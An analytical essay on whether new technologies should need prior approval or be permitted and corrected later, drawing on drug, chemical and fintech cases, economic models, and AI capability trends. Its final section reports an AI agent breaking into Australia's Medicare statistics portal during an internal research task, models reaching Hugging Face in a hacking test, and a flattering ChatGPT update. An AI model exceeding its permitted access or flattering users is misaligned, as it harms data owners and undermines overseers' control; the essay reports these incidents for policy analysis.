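Vioxx left the market in half the time ephedra took, and prior approval probably helped. The FDA received Merck's trial results, whereas ephedra makers did not have to report customers' complaints. But Vioxx was on sale for 64 months, 51 of them after the VIGOR trial. By the standard used for the other cases, the FDA did not catch the harm in time. Approval may also have increased exposure, since doctors were more willing to prescribe a drug the FDA had approved.

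Graham blamed the shift in the burden of proof after approval. Before approval, a company had to produce strong statistical evidence that its drug worked. Afterwards, he said, the FDA treated the drug as safe until someone proved the opposite with 95% certainty. (A 5% significance test does not measure the probability that a drug is dangerous, but his practical point stands.) The office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it, and he said it usually reacted to bad news with denial.

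Graham had a stake in this dispute, because his managers had pressed him to change his conclusions about Vioxx and he wanted a more powerful safety office. Still, the FDA approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis in August 2004, weeks before Merck withdrew it. Rezulin, a diabetes drug that caused liver failure, left the British market in December 1997 and the American one in March 2000. Both countries required prior approval, so the 27-month difference came from how they handled evidence after approval.

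Prior approval screens a product once, and after that the regulator faces much the same task as under a permissive default. Screening can stop a drug like thalidomide, but it protects much less against harms like those of Vioxx. Limiting those harms depends on someone continuing to collect data and being willing to act on it.

### The people who wait

Requiring approval also makes patients wait for drugs that turn out to be good. *Counterpoint*, an article Adam Thierer co-wrote in Communications of the ACM, argues that regulators overlook these patients because nobody can identify them. Its example is misoprostol, a stomach ulcer drug. The article says the drug's late approval in the 1980s led to as many as 15,000 deaths, but does not explain where that figure comes from.

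The basic calculation is simple. Let D be the delay in years, N the number of patients who would have taken the drug each year, m their yearly risk of dying without it, and e the share of those deaths that the drug prevents. The number of deaths due to the delay is then

D × N × m × e

Suppose a drug is delayed by three years, 500,000 patients a year would have taken it, two in 1,000 of them die each year without it, and it would prevent 40% of those deaths. The delay then results in 3 × 500,000 × 0.002 × 0.4 = 1,200 deaths that the drug would have prevented. Doubling any of the four inputs doubles the answer, and the number of patients and the share of deaths prevented are hard to know for a drug that is not yet on sale. An "up to" figure usually combines the highest plausible values of all four inputs.

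The tally should also include people harmed by the drugs themselves. Graham's higher estimate, spread evenly over the 64 months that Vioxx was on sale, comes to between 16,000 and 26,000 additional heart attacks and cardiac deaths a year, so on his figures a one-year delay would have prevented roughly that many. Misoprostol and Vioxx therefore support opposite conclusions about delay, and an advocate of either default can choose the drug that supports their case.

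A good estimate has to include every drug that an agency reviewed over some period. One method is to find a date when reviews became faster for reasons unrelated to the drugs, such as a larger staff. The researcher counts the extra months that patients had each drug, estimates the lives saved, and subtracts the deaths caused by drugs that later proved dangerous. Another method is to compare countries that approved the same drugs at different times. Both methods miss drugs that companies never developed because approval would have cost too much.

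*Counterpoint* makes a similar case for driverless cars. It cites a model from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, in which a regulatory delay of 5% leads to 15,500 additional road deaths and one of 25% leads to 112,400. These figures depend on how much safer the cars are, and the article says they could reduce deaths by up to 90%. At that rate, with about 40,000 American road deaths a year, they would save 36,000 lives annually once everybody used them. Delaying the whole spread of the cars by one year would eventually lead to about 36,000 additional deaths. The harm from caution can therefore also appear late, since hardly any of these deaths would occur in the first few years, when few people would have owned a driverless car.

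### Thierer's argument

In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer also argues that engineers improve products by studying how they fail in use, so a rule that forbids trials prevents discoveries that would have made the product safer. Rules written in advance will miss problems that nobody expected, and they tend to stay on the books. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated.

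Vioxx shows how testing can miss unexpected problems. Topol notes that the designers of the VIGOR trial had not anticipated heart trouble, so they collected incomplete data on it, and the decisive evidence came by accident from a trial about polyps. A longer approval process might have helped, but only if someone had thought to check for heart problems.

Thierer accepts strict controls in advance where the possible harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. Nuclear technologies, chemical technologies and autonomous weapons qualify to some degree. The list is reasonable for dangers people already understand, but less useful for late harms, which by definition are not immediate and which nobody can show to be probable at the start. PFAS caused irreversible harm, but their makers had sold them for decades before independent researchers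 could have demonstrated it.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes a related case for leaving new technologies to the general law of fraud, contract and injury. Dickinson argues that legislators who act early have to guess how a technology will develop, and that large companies shape the resulting rules to suit themselves. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there because it could not easily comply. Early rules can do this kind of harm, but under general law a victim has to know what caused the injury and prove it. Wilbur Tennant's lawsuit over PFOA came about half a century after the chemicals went on sale.

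### The early internet

American internet policy is the main success story for the permissive default. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. In its 1997 framework for electronic commerce, the Clinton administration asked governments to avoid undue restrictions and let the private sector lead. Nobody needed permission to open an online shop, a search engine or a social network. *Counterpoint* credits this policy with making American technology companies the most successful in the world, and says that more cautious countries, particularly in Europe, lost talent to more open ones.

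The policy probably helped. A licensing office in 1997 could hardly have judged a search engine or an online encyclopedia, and it might well have favoured the telephone companies. But the United States also had more venture capital, leading universities and a huge single-language market, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from the legal default. Europe did not require licences for most websites either, and in 2000 the EU shielded companies that host other people's content from liability, though less broadly than US law did.

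Section 230 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Lawsuits are one of the main remedies that are supposed to make prior approval unnecessary by correcting harm afterwards, and Section 230's immunity blocks many of them. *Counterpoint* nevertheless recommends both relying on existing law and expanding such immunities.

It is still disputed whether social media is a late harm of this policy. Teenagers who use it heavily tend to report worse mental health, but this may be partly because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. So many young people use these services that researchers struggle to find comparable non-users, the same difficulty that PFAS researchers had. The effects probably also differ between services and between children. The evidence does not yet justify counting the internet as a failure of the permissive default or concluding that the policy caused no late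 harm.

### Were the alarms false?

If precaution often led governments to restrict harmless things, there should be many examples. Hansen and Tickner looked for them in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm. They counted a case as genuine only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the risk did not exist.

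Four cases passed:

- the American response to swine flu in 1976
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on food irradiation
- the response to southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease

The costs were mainly economic, although the swine flu measures also led to some deaths. The researchers judged about a third of the 88 cases to be real risks. In another third, the science was unsettled. The rest included alarms that led to no regulation and cases where a measure reduced one risk but increased another.

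Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms, but their count of four depends heavily on how they define a false alarm. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, there would be about 33 false alarms, or 38% of the total. Proving that something is harmless is also very difficult. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category.

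The definition also excludes some harmful mistakes. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism frightened many parents, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some high-altitude forests, even though most forests showed no harm. Proof that a risk was above zero would not satisfy a critic who thought governments had overreacted to a small one.

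Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already criticized the method when the count first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox, a risk analyst, welcomed the attempt but objected that the researchers had labelled highly uncertain risks as real. In his view, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes, so their criteria could hide false alarms even if there were many. His objection is persuasive as a criticism of the proportion of risks classed as real, but it does not establish how many of the 88 cases were false.

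Some legal scholars go further than Hansen and Tickner and argue that there is little evidence that precaution has caused any discernible harm. Elsewhere, Thierer cites golden rice as a counterexample. Opponents of genetic modification delayed the crop, which was engineered to prevent a deadly vitamin deficiency, for more than ten years. He also points to the fossil fuels that countries burned because they had restricted nuclear power. These examples are serious, and evidence of harm would be thin if the victims of delay are hard to identify. But this doesn't establish how large the harm is, and advocates of permission who claim it is large still have to show it.

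### The products that nobody counts

Both sides are arguing from collections of cases that somebody chose for being memorable. What people remember depends on how a decision turned out.

| | Harmful product | Useful, harmless product |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Victims, lawsuits and official inquiries | In daily use, so nobody studies the decision |
| Blocked or never made | Usually unknown, because nobody used it | Usually unknown, because nobody misses it |

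Nearly all of the 34 case studies in the European Environment Agency's two volumes concern harmful products that governments allowed, so they can't show how often permissive regimes fail. Similarly, most of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases came from a few books and articles whose authors were looking for examples of overreaction, so the share that proved false is not the false-alarm rate for regulation in general. Readers also can't compare the four false alarms with the number of missed harms, because the researchers gathered the two sets of cases in different ways.

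Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the products before knowing how they turned out. Downing and colleagues did this by starting with every new medicine approved in a decade, and the Australian hip registry does it for implants. A similar study of the permissive default would list all the supplements or consumer chemicals that went on sale in a given year and follow them for twenty years. It would need a comparison group, because some people who buy supplements are already sick. To study useful products that regulators blocked, researchers could look at countries where people were already using them. European patients, for example, were often taking drugs that Americans were still waiting for. There is no such evidence for products that no company ever made, so any estimate of their value will depend on assumptions.

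## Under what conditions does permitting first and correcting later work?

Collections of memorable cases can't settle which default is better overall, but a small calculation shows how the choice for a single product depends on a few quantities.

### A two-period example

Suppose a new product brings society a benefit of 10, in any unit of money, in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 60 in each period of general use.

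Under a permissive default, everyone starts using the product in period one. If it is harmful, somebody detects this by the end of the period with probability q. The authorities then withdraw it and undo a share r of the damage already done. If nobody detects the harm, the product stays on sale. The expected value has four parts:

- Period one: 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2
- Period two, product harmless: 0.8 × 10 = 8
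- Period two, harm detected: 0.2 × q × r × 60 = 12qr
- Period two, harm missed: 0.2 × (1 − q) × (10 − 60) = −10(1 − q)

They add up to

−4 + 10q + 12qr

Under prior approval, the maker spends period one testing the product, and nobody benefits from the product during that time. If the tests catch a harmful product half the time, the expected value of prior approval is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.5 × (10 − 60) = 3. The table gives the expected value of permitting first, which is the better choice wherever that value exceeds 3.

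| Chance of detecting the harm | No damage undone | Half undone | All undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.0 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 20% | −2.0 | −0.8 | 0.4 |

Permitting first beats prior approval only if the chance of detecting harm is above 70% when no damage can be undone, 44% when half can be, and 32% when all can be. Better testing raises these thresholds. If tests caught 80% of harmful products, prior approval would be worth 6, and permitting first could never beat it unless some of the damage could be undone.

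The table also assumes that withdrawing a product works. If the product stays in use whatever the authorities do, and nobody can repair the damage, detecting the harm makes no difference and permitting first is worth −4.

A limited release can do better than either a full release or prior approval. Suppose that only a tenth of users get the product in period one and that no damage can be undone. If this smaller release still has a 90% chance of revealing the harm, its expected value is 6.8, compared with 5.0 for a full release. It beats a full release if that chance is above 72%, and prior approval if it is above 52%. But if the chance falls in proportion to the number of users, it is only 9%. If authorities then assumed the product was safe because no harm had appeared, and released it to everyone, the expected value would be −1.3.

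Limiting the release also has a drawback when damage is easy to repair. With 90% detection and all damage undone, the limited release is worth 7.9, half as much as a full one, because most people go without the product for a time. A limited release is therefore most useful when the damage is permanent and a small sample is enough to reveal it.

### If waiting is enough to learn

The example takes the chance of detection as given. Economists have asked how regulators learn about harm, and their advice on delay depends heavily on the answer.

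Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back, and the more capable the technology, the greater the damage. A sector should switch once

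gain from using it now > chance of a disaster now × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the least dangerous sectors should adopt the new technology first and the others later. Their numerical illustration starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen and assumes that, if it does, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. The chance then falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology when a disaster strikes would be unable to stop using it, and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

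If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption in this model because the possible damage also grows faster. More of the benefit also lies in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. The result reverses when the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

Firms left to themselves adopt new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting sectors with low potential damage use the technology freely and making the rest wait until a set date. They call this a "regulatory sandbox", though it differs from the FCA's supervised trials. In their model, some version of this policy is always better than no regulation.

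The case for delay assumes that society learns at the same speed however few people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for some harms, but not for those that depend on scale, such as Los Angeles smog. The model also assumes that everyone notices a disaster at once, which did not happen with PFAS contamination. The 40- and 60-year figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

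### If learning requires use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption. In his two-period model, if a share x of potential users adopt a harmful product in period one, the harm comes to light with probability x, so nobody learns of it unless someone uses the product.

Suppose first that the authorities can withdraw the product completely. Let b be the benefit per period, d the damage per period if the product is harmful, and δ the weight given to period two. Releasing the product to everyone is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is below

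(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from the draft's payoffs.) With the example's numbers and equal weight on both periods, the limit is 20/70, or about 29%. Without learning, it would be 10/60, or about 17%. At a 20% chance of harm, a regulator should therefore release the product despite an expected loss of 2 in period one, because the release makes possible an expected gain of 8 in period two.

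In this case, Gans's result is an argument against delay, because a regulator who waits gives up the benefits and learns nothing. Gans thinks laboratory testing suits products that behave much the same in the laboratory as in use, such as medicines and building materials. It is less informative when a product's effect depends on how people change their behaviour, as with a new social media algorithm.

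The result is more mixed when early users can't give up the product. The table applies Gans's set-up to the numbers from the example, again weighting both periods equally.

| Chance that the product is harmful | Best release in period one if nobody can learn | Best release in period one if use reveals harm |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Everyone | 57% of users |
| 18% | Nobody | 46% of users |
| 20% | Nobody | Nobody |

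The chance to learn makes an optimistic regulator more cautious, because it pays to keep some people out until the results arrive. It makes a mildly pessimistic regulator bolder, because a partial release might show that the product is safe. (Gans's formula would allow a partial release at 20% as well, but the expected value is slightly negative, so it is better not to start.)

For harms that appear late, the weak point is the assumption that a full release reveals any danger within one period. Near-universal exposure to PFAS made their harm harder to prove. In the two-period example, if the chance of detecting the danger is 20%, a full release results in a loss unless nearly all the damage can be undone. Gans has a strong argument against waiting passively, but a regulator learns from early release only if somebody is measuring the results.

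Most trials fall somewhere between these two models. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that early users provide the most information per person. If it takes κ users to learn about the risks for certain, a test with n users succeeds with probability

(n/κ)^α

where α is below 1. With κ = 10,000 and α = 0.5, a test with 2,500 users has a 50% chance of success and one with 100 users has a 10% chance. They recommend that the regulator first decide whether a product can go on sale immediately or needs a test on a limited group. After a test, the regulator uses the results to approve a wider release or withdraw the product.

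Guerreiro and colleagues prefer this procedure to a tax on expected harm. Developers may be more optimistic about the risks than the regulator, who can't set the right tax without observing how optimistic they are. The procedure still depends on being able to withdraw the product after the test.

### Quotas that move with the evidence

A developer usually knows more about its product than the regulator does and has more to gain from expanding it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) identifies the rule that gives the regulator the best worst-case result, whatever the developer may learn. The rule is a fixed fee and a hard quota on how far the developer can expand the technology, with no extra charge for expansion up to the quota.

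Below the quota, the developer responds fully to bad news. If the news is bad enough to make the developer stop, the regulator would have wanted to stop too. The quota guards against the opposite problem, in which the absence of bad news makes the developer just confident enough to continue, although a regulator with the same information would stop. In the model, a regulator who imposes no limit can suffer unlimited losses this way. (A tax that rises steeply enough can also prevent this.)

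Such confidence is especially misleading when harm appears late. Suppose a product has a 20% chance of being harmful and, if it is harmful, the harm has a 30% chance of becoming visible each year. After five years without visible harm, the chance that the product is harmful falls to about 4%. But if the injury takes ten years to appear, those five years provide no evidence and the chance is still 20%. Punctual repayments misled Chinese P2P savers in much the same way.

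The quota need not be permanent. If the regulator is also learning, the best rule in the model widens the quota as the regulator's own evidence of safety improves and tightens it if that evidence gets worse, regardless of how confident the developer is. This rule can hold back a good product for a while, because the regulator can't tell whether the developer's confidence is well founded. It also requires the regulator to have a source of evidence, which many regulators in the earlier cases lacked.

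In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a regulator who learns both from wider use and from the passage of time, when some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed. The rule that performs best in the worst case limits how much the technology can expand in each period, and the regulator adjusts that limit as evidence arrives. They show that the regulator would have no reason to abandon this rule halfway through. Slower expansion can also give people time to develop remedies. The paper leaves open where the limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it.

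### Wrongly permitting and wrongly forbidding

Once some evidence has arrived, the regulator has to decide whether it is strong enough to justify a ban. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, compares the cost of forbidding a harmless product with the cost of permitting a harmful one. The regulator should forbid the product if the evidence is more than k times as likely to appear when the product is harmful as when it is harmless, where

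k = (chance harmless / chance harmful) × (cost of wrongly forbidding / cost of wrongly permitting)

In one period of the earlier example, the loss is 10 from wrongly forbidding the product and 50 (the damage minus the benefit) from wrongly permitting it. That gives k = (0.8/0.2) × (10/50) = 0.8, so the regulator should forbid the product even if the evidence points neither way. If half the damage can be undone, the loss from wrongly permitting it falls to 20 and k rises to 2. The regulator should then permit the product unless the evidence is at least twice as likely if the product is harmful as if it is safe. A regulator should therefore require stronger evidence of harm before forbidding a product when more of the damage can be undone.

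If permitting a harmful product would be far worse than banning a harmless one, or the reverse, no realistic evidence will change the decision. Kaivanto calls these cases red lights and green lights. In the amber zone between them, the regulator should wait and monitor. A small trial helps keep a product in the amber zone because it limits the damage if the regulator is wrong. When scientific evidence barely distinguishes harmful products from harmless ones, the amber zone shrinks, and the decision is settled even if one error is only slightly worse than the other.

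On this view, mild versions of the precautionary principle and the pro-business "innovation principle" are compatible, since a regulator has to consider both the error of wrongly permitting a product and the error of wrongly restricting it. The regulator should also consider harm from whatever replaces the product. Some substitutes for CFCs, for example, proved toxic in animal tests. Keeping a choice open has value too. An irreversible release removes the chance to decide later with better evidence, which makes wrongly permitting it a more serious error.

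Kaivanto accepts that interest groups will dispute all these figures. The method also requires a list of what people will do with the product. He argues that nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose AI model, so a sandbox may suit a particular application of the model but not the model itself.

### Five conditions

The models treat detection and correction as single events, but in practice each takes several steps. Permitting first and correcting later is likely to work if:

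1. somebody collects data on outcomes and knows how many people used the product (the denominator);
2. investigators can trace the harm to its source;
3. an authority can act without new legislation;
4. it acts faster than the product spreads;
5. people can repair the damage or take the product back.

The first three conditions determine how likely a harm is to lead to a correction. If each has an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 51%. In the two-period example, that is too low to justify permitting first when none of the damage can be undone.

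To meet the third condition, a regulator must be able to use its legal power in practice. The FDA could ban a dangerous supplement, but it took about nine years to meet the burden of proof for ephedra. Delay can also make a power harder to use. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers and a new industry whose standing rises as its market grows.

The fourth condition follows from the earlier delay formula, since the amount of use grows less than twofold during the response lag only if the lag is shorter than the doubling time. The fifth condition corresponds to r in the example and to the assumption that a withdrawal works.

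The conditions can partly make up for one another. A regulator can miss more of the damage if most of it can be repaired, but the other four conditions have to be much more reliable when the damage is permanent.

### How the earlier cases compare

The ratings below are judgements based on the case histories in the earlier sections. "Partly" covers a wide range.

| Case | Data with a denominator | Traceable | Power to act | Faster than spread | Reversible | Caught in time? |
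|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tributyltin, Arcachon Bay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, locally |
| CFCs | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Slowly | Probably, just |
| ASR hip, Australia | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Customers' assets, Canadian crypto platforms | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Only for later customers |
| P2P lending, Britain | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No serious harm |
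| P2P lending, China | No | Only after collapse | Partly | No | No | No |
| Cryptocurrency mining, China | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | Unclear |
| Ephedra | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| PFAS | No | Only after decades | No | No | No | No |
| Vioxx (prior approval) | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Legal services, Utah | Partly | Partly | Yes | Untested | Partly | Unknown |

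The cases at the two extremes fit the pattern well. Arcachon Bay met nearly every condition, and PFAS met almost none. The table includes Vioxx because the conditions also apply to an approved product once it is on sale.

Several other cases don't fit these conditions well. The American ban on CFC aerosols was based on theory, so a well-understood mechanism can evidently substitute for outcome data. The conditions also matter less when the potential harm is small. British peer-to-peer lending did no serious harm despite light supervision, largely because the market was small.

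The five conditions leave out an authority's willingness to act. The Chinese state, for example, had ample power to stop cryptocurrency mining but waited about two years to do so.

The Australian hip registry had the best data of all the cases, but its warning never led to a binding restriction. The Utah case supports neither side because its complaint data are too weak to show whether the court has missed any harm.

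The conditions also match the outcomes partly by definition, because a harm caught in time is defined in nearly the same terms as conditions four and five. The first three conditions are a more independent test, and they match the outcomes less closely. For example, the Canadian regulators had almost no outcome data and still protected later customers.

The 11 chosen cases in the table can illustrate the conditions but cannot show how much each one matters, because five conditions rated only yes or no can combine in 32 ways. Where almost every condition failed, as with PFAS, nobody can tell which failure mattered most. Raters also know how the cases ended, which may bias their ratings. Someone rating the ASR XL in 2007, when it still looked like a good implant, might have rated it differently.

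## How do new capabilities and harms of general-purpose AI appear after release?

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, unlike a hip implant, which has one purpose that the surgeon knows before the first operation. Other companies also build the model into products that its developer never sees.

New abilities and harms of general-purpose AI come to light after release in four ways. Testers may have missed something the model could already do. People may add to the model's abilities by connecting it to other software. Users may think of uses that nobody intended. Some effects arise only when many people use a model at once, or when many AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) operate at the same time.

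### Abilities that testing misses

An emergent capability is an ability that people discover during testing or use and that nobody predicted from smaller or earlier models. Jason Wei and colleagues made the idea prominent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which collected tasks, such as arithmetic with long numbers, on which small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. If abilities arrive this way, tests of today's model are of little help in predicting what the next one can do.

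Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring could create the jump. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is p^10.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
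| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. When the three researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the sudden jumps in arithmetic scores became smooth curves.

This criticism helps forecasters, who can extend a smooth curve, but it is less reassuring for regulators because many real tasks give no partial credit. A computer program with one wrong line may not run, so a model's usefulness for programming can jump even if its underlying skill grows smoothly. Testers can foresee the jump only if they measure the right underlying skill, which requires knowing beforehand which ability to worry about.

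Tests can also miss a fault because they measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said the update had done well in its standard tests and users in a small trial had liked it, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Like Utah's client surveys, a trial that measures satisfaction will miss bad advice that people like.

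### Abilities that people add

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do by prompting, tools, further training or combination with other software. Even simple repetition helps. If a model solves a certain problem in 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 60 attempts. A tester who tries the problem ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only failures and might conclude that the model can't solve it. A user with a program that runs the model many more times and checks each answer would probably find that it can. This works only if the program can recognise a correct answer, so repetition helps most with tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the results.

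A test on release day measures the model with the tools available then. If better tools appear a year later, the same model can do more without being changed. This did not happen in any of the earlier cases; the ASR hip, for example, gained no new abilities after surgery.

### Effects that need many users

Even a thorough test involves far fewer people than general use. Suppose one user in a million would think of a particular harmful use. A group of 1,000 testers has about a 0.1% chance of including such a person, while 100 million users would include about 100. The developer may not hear from any of them, because people who find a profitable misuse have a reason to keep it secret.

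Other harms, like Los Angeles smog, come from scale and do not depend on anyone's ingenuity. If ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good job candidates and their errors are independent, a good candidate has a one in ten billion chance of being rejected by all ten. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is 10%. An auditor who examined any single employer would find the same error rate in both cases, so only a comparison across employers would reveal the problem.

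### How fast abilities grow

The most widely used measure of the pace of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the statistics. METR's original method assumes that a model's probability p of completing a task that takes a person t minutes follows

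log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The researchers estimate α and β for each model. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α/β is 8, for example, the horizon is 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. Each increase of 1 in α/β doubles the horizon.

Horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Over a response lag of twelve months, the horizon would grow by a factor of

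2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

Over a lag of 17 months, which is what Canada's regulators needed for their first crypto platform, the factor would be about 26.

The pace has changed. The first three rows below use doubling times from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), and METR's newer figure comes from a different set of tasks.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in twelve months |
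|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | About 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, to August | About 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's update of November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

A regulator who planned in 2024 for a fourfold rise during a one-year lag would now face a tenfold one.

In most of the earlier cases, the product stayed the same while more people came to use it. With AI, the product also changes during the lag. By the time a rule takes effect, the developer may have already replaced the model that the evidence was about, and a limit based on that model's abilities may be too low or aimed at the wrong thing.

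### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon of any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error would turn the tenfold rise into something between eightfold and thirteenfold. By comparison, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the reanalysis could not rule out that METR may have hired stronger people to time the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

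A tenfold increase in task length also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. For most other task lengths, difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

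Long tasks are hard to measure because people have to do them first. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind its original measure had taken people eight hours or less. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate.

Forecasts based on the trend have had mixed results. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66), and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, but this figure can't be compared with the original forecast because METR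 had switched to harder tasks in the meantime.

The trend also covers only some kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI found an acceleration in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. In METR's update, models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, people still have to design the tests that might reveal an unexpected ability.

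Researchers can predict the general pace of progress fairly well for a few months ahead, but not which ability will appear next or what people will do with it.

METR's measure also describes capability, not harm. A tenfold longer horizon does not mean ten times as many injuries, because harm also depends on who has access, what safeguards apply and how well potential victims protect themselves. A 50% success rate is too low for a hospital to rely on, but a criminal who loses nothing by failing can try again. A capability may therefore become dangerous before it is reliable enough for careful users.

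### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to reach non-public data at another government agency, the agent retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament.

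| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the incident | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
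| The government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

(Other accounts date the breach to 18 June, which is the same moment in American time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) therefore counts 84 days to the email.)

OpenAI noticed nothing for the first 54 of the 97 days, and then took another four weeks to tell the agency. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A legal duty to report incidents could shorten those four weeks, but not the time before OpenAI noticed. The government added two more weeks, partly because OpenAI wrote to a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

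OpenAI found the Medicare portal breach only because another breach led it to search the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. In that other breach, OpenAI's models accessed Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, during a test of their hacking ability. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, had warned about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July.

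With so many runs, even very rare misconduct will occur. By the earlier rule of three, 10,000 test runs without an incident are still consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 incidents in a billion runs. Testing before such a programme starts cannot rule out incidents, so someone has to monitor the actual runs.

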